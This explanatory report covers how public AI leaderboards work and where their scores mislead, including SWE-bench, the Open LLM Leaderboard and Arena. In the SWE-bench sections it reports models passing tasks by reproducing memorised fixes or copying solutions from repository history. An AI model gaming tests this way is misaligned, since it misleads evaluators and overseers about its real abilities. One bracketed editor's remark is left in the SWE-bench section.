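# Public AI leaderboards as tools for forecasting and public understanding

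## What a public AI leaderboard measures and how far a score can be trusted

A public AI leaderboard is an updated ranking or chart of AI models based on their results on shared tests or on users' votes. Most of the prominent ones cover language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers first used leaderboards to compare methods. Now forecasters also extrapolate from them, betting markets pay out according to which company ranks first on a given day, and journalists publish the charts to show how fast the technology is moving. Of the best-known leaderboards, Arena ranks models by public vote, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, and one from the research group METR charts the length of the tasks that models can finish.

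Most leaderboards are based on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which an evaluator gives to many models to compare them. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options, and the score is the percentage of right answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from the history of open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of each problem and the code from before it was fixed, and gets credit only if its own fix passes a set of tests that it never sees.

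### What goes into a score besides the model

To repair code, a model needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, and the choice of harness can change the score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmark results, found that switching the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three harnesses on another coding benchmark and found smaller gaps of 0 to 8 percentage points, nearly all within the margin of error. But that comparison used only 50 tasks, so an 8-point gap is a difference of four tasks, and the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

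The computing resources available during a test also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, in which the company kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources. Scores were 6 points higher with the most generous resources than with the most limited. On one task, some models began by installing a large collection of statistics packages, and under tight limits the machine ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution.

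Scores from different versions of a benchmark or index may also not be comparable, and sometimes a new version isn't clearly numbered. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced one of the tests in its Coding Agent Index. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, at 73. Anyone who plotted the index across that month without knowing about the replacement would have mistaken the 11-point rise for an improvement in ability.

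Saturation creates the opposite illusion, a plateau. A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this is. For each of 60 benchmarks, they divided the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models by the statistical error of that gap, then converted the ratio R into an index, exp(−R²). A gap half the size of its error gives 0.78, and a gap twice its error gives 0.02. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7 or more, which the study classes as high saturation.

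The count of 29 is uncertain because it depends on how the index is calculated. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions to stop very large benchmarks from dominating, so a 500-question test counts as if it had about 22. This makes models look harder to tell apart. When Akhtar and colleagues used the true number instead, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them remained in the same band. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so a test on which all the leading models do equally badly can be classed as saturated.

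### Who produced the number

Some operators run the models themselves. Epoch AI does this for part of its benchmarking hub, and it publishes logs of each question, answer and score for most of those tests. For other benchmarks, it imports results from official leaderboards or other primary sources, and it says it knows less about how those results were produced.

Developers also report results for their own models, usually on launch day. Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. It attributes the gap to differences in settings, which evaluators often don't report. A ten-point gap can arise without dishonesty. In its later article on benchmarking, Epoch AI found that developers' GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs.

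Votes are a different kind of evidence, collected without an answer key. A user types a request, reads two anonymous answers and picks the one they prefer, and the operator computes ratings from many such choices. The ratings measure the preferences of the users who took part, and may not reflect whether the answers were correct.

Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found no standard design among the 24 leaderboards for text, image, speech and video models that they examined in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*. Their table lists 15 that rely on benchmarks and 9 that rely on votes. Of the 24, 17 make their evaluation data public and 13 let outsiders submit a model. Artificial Analysis, which accounts for several of the entries, offers no clear guidance on how it chooses the models it lists. The US standards institute, NIST, is still drafting its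 advice. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Open tests and closed tests

When an operator publishes the questions, anyone can rerun the test, look for mistakes in the answer key and argue about what the score means. But language models learn from text gathered across the internet, and published questions end up in that text. The presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data is called contamination, and it raises the model's score without raising its ability. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

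The usual defence is a held-out set, test questions that the operator keeps from the public and from developers so that nobody can train on them. NIST (2026) has opened a government testbed where developers volunteer their models and the institute scores them on data they have not seen. Held-out questions are hard to keep secret because an evaluator who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send every question to the company under test, which could log them. A closed test therefore becomes less reliable with use unless someone keeps replacing the questions.

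Keeping the questions private also means that readers have to trust the operator. Outsiders can't check for bad questions, and the operator's other business could affect the results. Truong and colleagues give the example of Scale AI, which runs a set of private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to AI developers. Its test tasks might resemble the data its clients have bought, which would favour those clients even if no questions leaked. By contrast, the operators of Stanford's HELM publish nearly all prompts, outputs and scoring scripts, and accept the risk that developers will train models on them.

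As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key and the rules for marking answers and adding up the marks. The design is the statement of what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The College Board does much the same with the SAT, the American university admissions test, guarding the questions but publishing specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

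Keeping the questions private while publishing the test's design is a sensible remedy for memorisation, but the design alone does not let an outsider find a question with the wrong answer. Somebody has to see the questions to check them, and how well the compromise works depends on how independent that person is. Secrecy also does not keep a test useful indefinitely. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, but this is weak evidence because their sample included only four private benchmarks. A test can also saturate simply because models have learned to do the tasks.

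### How much of a lead is luck

A model that answers 350 of 500 questions correctly scores 70%. A different 500 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates how much scores vary between such sets. For questions marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. Here the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, the conventional range around an estimate to allow for limited data, extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which here gives a range of about 66% to 74%. Another model's score of 71% is well inside that range.

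A strict comparison uses the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, that error would be √(2.05² + 2.05²), or 2.9 points. It is smaller when they answer the same questions, because models tend to get the same ones wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the error is about 2 points, so a one-point lead is only half a standard error. Establishing that lead at the 95% level would take roughly 8,000 questions.

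The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Models also vary from one attempt to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* analyzed 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could shift by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. Given these problems and the hardware effects, Anthropic advises treating leads of under 3 points on such tests with skepticism until the set-ups are known to match.

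How much sampling error matters depends on how the score is used. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the whole population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be included in the test, so two models can differ reliably on the first measure but not on the second. A bet on which model will top a leaderboard depends only on the published scores, but forecasting what AI will be able to do requires the wider measure. Sampling error is mostly a problem for rankings, because it can easily reverse first and second place but cannot produce a rise of 50 points.

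### The case of SWE-bench Verified

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces sampling error, but it doesn't fix questions that are faulty or that the model has already seen. SWE-bench Verified turned out to have both problems. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept 500 that they judged fair. Its scores became standard in launch announcements for new models. OpenAI later stopped reporting them and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

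The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Often the hidden tests required a detail that the description left out. One task, from the code-checking tool pylint, required a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions never mentioned, so valid repairs that used another name failed. Other tests checked work that the description didn't ask for. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests checked the repair of three.

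The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI selected, though people have sometimes taken it to describe the whole benchmark.

[The second half of that sentence, about how people have read the figure, has no source and should be removed.] It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If an honest solver failed all of them, it could score at most about 84%, only three points above the record at the time.

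Some models were passing tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions did not require, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter was added around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, over 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of the original repairs, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification code. This is strong evidence that the models had seen particular tasks. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this exposure added overall, but if memory explains all 31 of GPT-5.2's solutions, they account for 6 points of its score.

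OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. These figures imply that the best model passed some of the broken tasks. Tests that accept incomplete fixes would explain part of that, as would copying. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in June after finding that some models copied the solution from a project's stored history.

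### Four questions for any leaderboard

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) uses the SWE-bench case to argue for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. It would address one of four questions worth asking about every leaderboard, namely what an outsider can check.

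One question is what a leaderboard adds to forecasting or public understanding. An accurate ranking can still give a forecaster nothing to extrapolate, and a chart that informs specialists can mislead a newspaper reader. Another question is what happens when the measure changes. Operators repair tasks, replace tests and retire whole benchmarks, and a trend line or a bet stays valid only if they keep old versions available and say what they changed. The last question is who pays to write and run the tests. The money may come from donors, customers or the companies whose models appear on the leaderboard.

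## The Open LLM Leaderboard, opened in 2023 and closed in 2025

In 2023 a team at Hugging Face, a company known for hosting AI models that anyone can download, tried to reproduce the published results of several language models and found it nearly impossible. Developers had released scores without the code, or had chosen prompts and settings that showed their model at its best. So the team built a page where every model got the same questions in the same order. The page drew more than two million visitors in ten months, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, and about 300,000 people a month took part through submissions and discussions.

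### How a model got its score

Anyone could submit a model with public weights (the numbers that training produces) that ran on a stable release of Hugging Face's software library. The company then tested it on its own computers with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a library of tests and scoring code from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI. The leaderboard began with four benchmarks and grew to six, covering school science, common sense, general knowledge, common falsehoods and arithmetic word problems. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* includes the exact command for rerunning them and links to each model's inputs and outputs.

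The leaderboard excluded commercial models such as GPT-4. Hugging Face explains in its *FAQ* that developers can change a closed model without notice, and that it could not run such models on its own cluster. Excluding them made the scores easier to check, but it also meant that the top of the chart showed the best open model, which was not necessarily the best model overall.

Results on the leaderboard were harder to hide than those on a developer's own page, but they could be removed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) calls them "public and immutable", yet the maintainers took down a model that had been deleted by mistake after Toten5 asked them to in *Model deletion from LLM leaderboard*. Developers who wanted to update a model also had to request removal of the old entry before resubmitting. A separate public file recorded who had submitted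 what.

### One benchmark, three scores

The leaderboard's MMLU scores for LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, were far below the ones Meta had published. MMLU is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face ran the same models through three public versions of the test code: EleutherAI's, the MMLU creators', and the one in Stanford's HELM.

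| Model | EleutherAI (January 2023) | Original | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 48.8% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
| LLaMA-30B | 45.7% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| Falcon-40B | 52.7% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 33.3% | 26.2% | 25.6% |

Falcon-40B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked first under EleutherAI's code and third under the other two. Analytics India Magazine reported that Yao Fu, a researcher outside Hugging Face, had also found LLaMA ahead of Falcon when he tested them with plain prompts.

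The prompts differed only in details such as an extra "Question:" or "Choices:". The bigger difference was in what counted as the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model would have written something else. HELM required the model to produce the right letter. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each with its letter and full text. That method narrowed the gap between models' scores. Strong models lost up to 15 points, while GPT-NeoX, which was barely above the 25% expected from guessing on the other two versions, gained seven.

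None of the three MMLU scores was a mistake, so a score meant little without the code that produced it. Hugging Face could trace why they differed because all three programs were public, and it listed the exact version of each. EleutherAI's volunteers then changed their code to match the original MMLU code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard. Anyone who had saved earlier scores to plot a trend would have had to start again.

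Some questions about reproducibility remained after the code was published. In August 2023, ykoreeda reported in *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023) that averaging the subject scores did not give the leaderboard's MMLU figure. A maintainer replied that Hugging Face processed the output further with its own code. Other developers did not adopt a common method either. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) complains that model makers were still using non-standard prompts for MMLU, citing Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra as an example.

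### Training for the test

A high rank brought attention, and sometimes job offers or investors, so people began building models for the leaderboard. In the thread *Brainstorming*, the user xxyyy123 complained that the top places had gone to models made by merging the weights of existing models and then training the result further on preferred answers. Another user in the thread compared the scores of Mistral-7B, a popular open model, with the best score any modified version had reached on each test. The gains were 35.3 points on GSM8K (the arithmetic problems) and 30.6 on TruthfulQA (the common falsehoods), but only 1.1 on MMLU.

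Such uneven gains look like training for particular tests, and Hugging Face later named GSM8K and TruthfulQA as the two benchmarks whose data had ended up in some training sets. But the gains do not prove memorisation, because training on similar problems can also improve a model's arithmetic. Users in the thread disagreed about what counted as legitimate training.

Users who suspected that a model had been trained on test questions, or was an unacknowledged copy of another model, could open a public discussion. If the complaint held up, the leaderboard showed the word "Flagged" beside the model's name, with a link to the discussion and advice that readers should probably ignore the entry. The developer could contest the flag in the discussion. A maintainer admitted that it was hard to know what a model had been trained on, and said the team was working on detection software. One participant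 argued that flagging created a perverse incentive, because developers who published their training data were the easiest to catch, so dishonest ones would stop publishing it.

### The 2024 rebuild

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six benchmarks. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, the school science test. Besides the contamination, there were errors in MMLU's answer key, and GSM8K's code treated a colon as the end of an answer, which cut off models that wrote at length.

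The new tests were harder, but most were just as public. MMLU-Pro had ten answer options per question instead of four, and experts had reviewed its questions. GPQA contained graduate-level science questions, with access restricted to limit leaks. MATH Level 5 included only the hardest problems from a collection of school competition problems, and MuSR contained puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries. IFEval tested whether a model followed instructions such as including a given keyword. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) consisted of 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten people.

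Hugging Face also changed how it averaged the scores. A model that guesses gets about 25% on a four-option test and 10% on a ten-option one, so equal raw scores can mean different things. The new scale set guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − chance) / (100 − chance)

The leaderboard rescaled scores so that random guessing counted as 0 and a perfect score as 100. A raw 30% became 22 on MMLU-Pro but only 7 on GPQA. Rescaling could also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gets 52% on a two-option test and 0% on a test with written answers, while model B gets 40% and 10%. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. Guessing would get about 50% on the first test, so A's 52% becomes 4 and B's 40% becomes 0. B then has the higher average, 5 to 2.

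Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct led the new ranking with 43.0, ahead of Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.7. Hugging Face named five models from the old top ten, including these two, whose positions had stayed relatively stable. The company had started with a hand-picked group of models and was still waiting for the public to submit the rest, so the new ranking doesn't show that the other five owed their old places to contamination. Fixes to the evaluation also changed some positions. Several models from the Chinese company 01.AI had scored zero on GSM8K because of the colon, but did well on the new mathematics test.

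When Hugging Face rebuilt the leaderboard, it archived the old results and began a new chart, on which scores started much lower. The old and new scores were correlated but had no common scale, so forecasters could not continue a trend line from 2023.

### Why it closed

The second version had evaluated 4,576 models when it stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025. According to Kearns, the maintainers considered it obsolete because models were improving at reasoning and at agentic work (tasks they carry out over many steps), which its six benchmarks did not assess. Hugging Face and Clémentine Fourrier, who led the project, both put the total for the two versions at over 11,000 models.

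Hugging Face ran the leaderboard's tests in spare time on its research cluster. The first version used a single machine with eight H100s, then among Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, but the cost can't be estimated without knowing how long the tests ran. Computing capacity was still scarce. In 2024 the company replaced first-come, first-served testing with a queue ordered by users' votes, partly because some people submitted many variants of a model at once.

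The day after the closure, a Hugging Face employee, burtenshaw, recommended other leaderboards, starting with Chatbot Arena, the public-vote ranking now called Arena. Burtenshaw argued that spreading the work was more sustainable than "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs". In an angry reply, one user pointed out that hobbyists had lost a neutral place to compare their own models with official figures. None of the specialised leaderboards in the post directly replaced that service. Hugging Face now shows benchmark results published in models' own repositories, as its *Leaderboards and Evaluations* explains, and hosts rankings that its users run.

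Papers with Code, a Meta-backed site that collected benchmark results from research papers, also closed in 2025. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, announced that it would archive its *Leaderboards* site in mid-May that year and accept no new submissions, though it planned to keep showing past results. These two sites and the Open LLM Leaderboard were free to use, so each depended on one organisation's willingness to keep funding it.

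### What the archive was still good for

The leaderboard's results remained available after it closed. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds about 7,000 datasets from the first version, and the second version's records were also public. Kearns used the second version's records for an Oxford master's thesis, released in February 2026, on construct validity (whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure).

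Ilić and Gignac had earlier analysed 591 models from the leaderboard's first version and found that one underlying factor accounted for about two thirds of the variation in scores. They called it "Artificial General Ability", by analogy with general intelligence in people. Kearns suspected that it was mostly a stand-in for size, since larger models tend to do better at everything. The thesis tests this on 4,395 models and 19 groups of BBH questions. A conventional analysis again produced a dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and a model's number of parameters (adjustable weights) explained 47% of the differences in that factor.

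Kearns's results do not fully support the conclusion that the general factor is a proxy for size. Size leaves more than half of the variation in the factor unexplained. After Kearns removed the effect of size from each score, the average correlation between question groups fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. When Kearns converted the scores to a logistic scale, which stretches differences near the top and bottom, the dominant factor split into two of similar weight, even in a version of the analysis that ignored size. Many of the models are also closely related, but Kearns dropped only entries with missing results. Ilić and Gignac had cut 3,862 entries to 591 to remove redundant ones.

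A second experiment is more useful to forecasters. Kearns hid one group of questions at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of models to predict how the strongest 20% would do on the hidden group. The average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's method, 1.47 for an existing method that also used the other scores, and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and a single group of questions accounts for about 70% of it. Size alone gave the worst predictions on all 19 groups, so a model's results on other tests were a much better guide to its result on a hidden one than its size was. The strongest 20% were not necessarily the newest models, so the experiment does not show how well the method would predict future ones.

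Kearns could do this work only because Hugging Face had kept the raw files, which contain each model's scores for each group of BBH questions. The leaderboard itself displayed only one BBH score per model. Later researchers can use the same files to challenge Ilić and Gignac's general factor, or Kearns's explanation of it, without Hugging Face's help. The archive includes contaminated scores, but researchers can use its files to look for them. Because the test code and most of the questions are public, someone could still add a new open model to the series if they were willing to pay for the computing and to use tests that the maintainers had already judged out of date.

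## Arena, which ranks models by public vote

Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the project in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It became a company called LMArena, which later shortened its name to Arena. The public keeps supplying new questions, so Arena has no answer key to leak into training data, whereas some of the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests did leak. Developers can still learn what voters like, and the main dispute about Arena is whether a few large companies have had far more opportunity to do so than other developers.

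### From votes to ratings

Users can vote for a model or declare a tie, and they see the models' names only after they vote. If they choose the two models themselves, in Side by Side mode, Arena does not count their votes towards the public ranking.

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour any model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead computes Bradley–Terry ratings, using a method from 1952. It gives each model a number, then adjusts all the numbers together until the gaps between them fit the recorded votes as well as possible. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap, which is A's rating minus B's:

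P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would change none of these predictions, so a rating is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings, unlike a score of 70% on a test.

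Arena (2026) published a text leaderboard on 22 November that covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a score of 1,527, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was seventh with 1,503. With a 24-point gap, the leader would win only about 53% of votes against the seventh-place model, calculated as 1/(1 + 10^(−24/400)).

| Opponent | Place | Rating | Leader's expected win rate |
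|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2nd | 1,520 | 51% |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 4th | 1,512 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 7th | 1,503 | 53% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 15th | 1,493 | 55% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | below 15th | 1,481 | 57% |
| Granite 4.1 8B (IBM) | below 15th | 1,305 | 78% |

The model in first place would beat the one in fifteenth by 55 votes to 45, probably a smaller gap than a newspaper reader would imagine from their ranks. Even Granite, a small model that costs about a cent per task, would win more than a fifth of its votes against the leader. Many everyday requests are presumably easy enough for both models to answer well, so voters choose by taste. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company added an Expert ranking in November 2025 that uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts and separates models more sharply.

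The ratings are also uncertain, especially for models with few votes. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a December 2025 table with only 51,497 votes, gave the leading model a rating of 1,518, plus or minus 33, based on 377 votes. The model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 23rd. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that the standard error of a model's rating is about 347/√n points, where n is its number of votes, if its opponents are evenly matched with it and their ratings are already known. For 377 votes, that is 18 points, or a 95% interval of plus or minus 35, which is close to Arena's own figure.

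By the same arithmetic, each model would need about 19,000 votes to establish the first-place model's 7-point lead over second place in November 2026. Older models can have that many, but new ones start with far fewer. Betting markets pay out based on which company is first, so a bet can depend on a difference that few users would notice and that may be due to chance.

### Style control and other corrections

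Voters tend to prefer long and neatly formatted answers, even when the content is no better. Arena's remedy, style control, adds a term to the formula for differences in length and in formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(gap + style effect)/400))

Arena estimates the effect of style from the votes, at the same time as the ratings. If the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 55% of the time, length is worth 35 points. Style control would subtract those points from the rating of a model that always writes more than its opponent. The resulting rating estimates how a model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

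The correction treats extra length as padding even when an answer is longer because it includes something useful. It also cannot remove the effect of qualities that nobody has measured, such as charm or flattery. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently, so it returned the search leaderboard to plain Bradley–Terry ratings while it studied the problem.

Arena later used the same technique on other biases. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles, or comparisons between two models. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat had an advantage. Arena added a term for each effect when it started counting these votes in May.

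Arena also discards votes. In July 2025 it reported removing around 10% of them because too many users had sent the same prompt, and just under 4% because the user had tried to make a model reveal its name. Since September 2025 it has removed users whose voting looks statistically abnormal. All these choices can move a model up or down even if the model hasn't changed. The changelog describes them in unusual detail, which helps anyone following a trend in the ratings, but it is harder to work out how many points each change added or removed.

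### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place on Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes users who were confused to find it worse than models that ranked below it. Meta had entered a different version from theirs, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which it had tuned for conversation.

In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Arena said that Meta's reading of the rules was not what Arena expected from developers and that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers for themselves, promised to add the public version and updated its policy.

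The public version ranked 260th in November 2026. Most of the models above it were newer, but it was also behind two older ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024 (236th) and Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B (252nd). The second place in April was therefore a poor guide to how fast open models were catching up.

### Private tests, vote data and quiet removals

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured a few large developers. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and they began the study because Arena seemed to be showing one of those models too rarely. They disclosed this interest in the result, and their co-authors include researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other universities. The team combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and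 April 2025.

Arena let developers enter unreleased models under code names and did not require them to publish the results. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' responses about their identity. In their best-known finding, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, tested shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private versions from academic labs, and inferred that only some developers knew they could test several versions at once.

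"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found large differences in developers' access to data. When Arena sends a user's prompt to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can keep it. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared an estimated 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Part of this inequality came from an earlier published policy, under which Arena picked the top ten models for battles more often to give visitors a better experience.

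Singh and colleagues tested the effect of Arena data by training versions of a model on different mixtures with the same total budget. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. The experiment shows that a developer could use the data to do better on Arena without making a generally better model, though not that OpenAI or Google did so.

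In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena thanked the researchers and said it planned improvements, but disputed some of the paper's numbers, including a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. Arena put the share at 40.9%. The paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagreed about which models to call open.

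The third complaint was about removals. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing in battles and that Arena had not notified their developers. Of those, 64% were open-weight or open-source. Removals can distort the ratings of the models that remain. The Bradley–Terry method can compare two models that have never been matched, but only through a chain of opponents that links them. If Arena removes old models before matching them with enough new ones, few votes connect the two generations, and those votes cover only what users were asking at the time.

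This is a particular problem for forecasters because a chart of the highest rating over several years depends on these links. In July 2025 Arena began giving more weight to battles between models that had rarely met, which widened its confidence intervals and produced more ties. Reweighting can correct an imbalance in the votes, but it doesn't add comparisons between models that never met.

### How testing many versions inflates a score

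In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference could easily arise by chance. But a developer who could publish the higher score and hide the lower one would have moved up four places without improving the model.

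The expected gain grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, which is what about 1,200 votes would give. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten ratings will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 15 points, above the true value. With 27 versions, it will be about 20 points above.

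In November 2026, first and fourth place on the text leaderboard were exactly 15 points apart, so luck of this kind could close the whole gap. There is no evidence that Gemini 4 Carbon got its lead this way, but the table does not show how many versions Google tested or what the others scored.

Differences between real candidates add a second effect. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in Cohere's own tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The gap may reflect both luck and a real difference in how much voters liked them. The paper gives inconsistent estimates of the combined effect. In a simulation reported in the main text, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box gives about 100 points for 10 versions. Arena disputed the 100-point figure, and the inconsistency is a good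 reason not to rely on it.

Arena first responded to the complaint about selection by saying, as Willison quoted it, that it published only the score of the model that a developer released. Willison was disappointed, because a developer could still test dozens of versions and release whichever scored highest. He was right that publishing a single score does not remove the bias. The Decoder reported that Arena also said the tests were open to all developers and that it tried to meet every request within its capacity. Equal access would make the contest fairer, but every new score would still be too high if each developer released the version that had the luckiest result.

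New votes reduce the bias. If a model launches with 1,200 private votes and a score that is 15 points too high by luck, another 10,800 votes after its release shrink the error to about 1.5 points, even if Arena keeps the old votes. The distortion is greatest in the first days after a launch, when newspapers are most likely to report the ranking. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

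Other rules address the Maverick problem directly. Under Arena's policy, updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), a developer must confirm in writing that the version it tested privately is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. Developers cannot back out of a test of a model that is already public, because Arena commits in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* to finishing the test and publishing the score.

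Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time. Arena still publishes a score only for the version that goes public, and says that developers test different numbers of versions "depending on their needs".

### Testing published leads against hidden selection

The number of hidden versions is usually secret, so nobody can subtract the right number of points. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead ask how many versions a developer could have tested before its published lead stopped being evidence that any of them was really better than the rival.

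Their answer depends on how similar the hidden versions are. If all of them make the same mistakes on the same questions, they get almost the same score, and testing more of them offers few extra chances of a lucky result. If their scores vary independently, every attempt counts in full. Yang and Chen measure a lead in standard errors and calculate how large it must be to keep the risk of a false claim at 5%. These are the thresholds in their main scenario:

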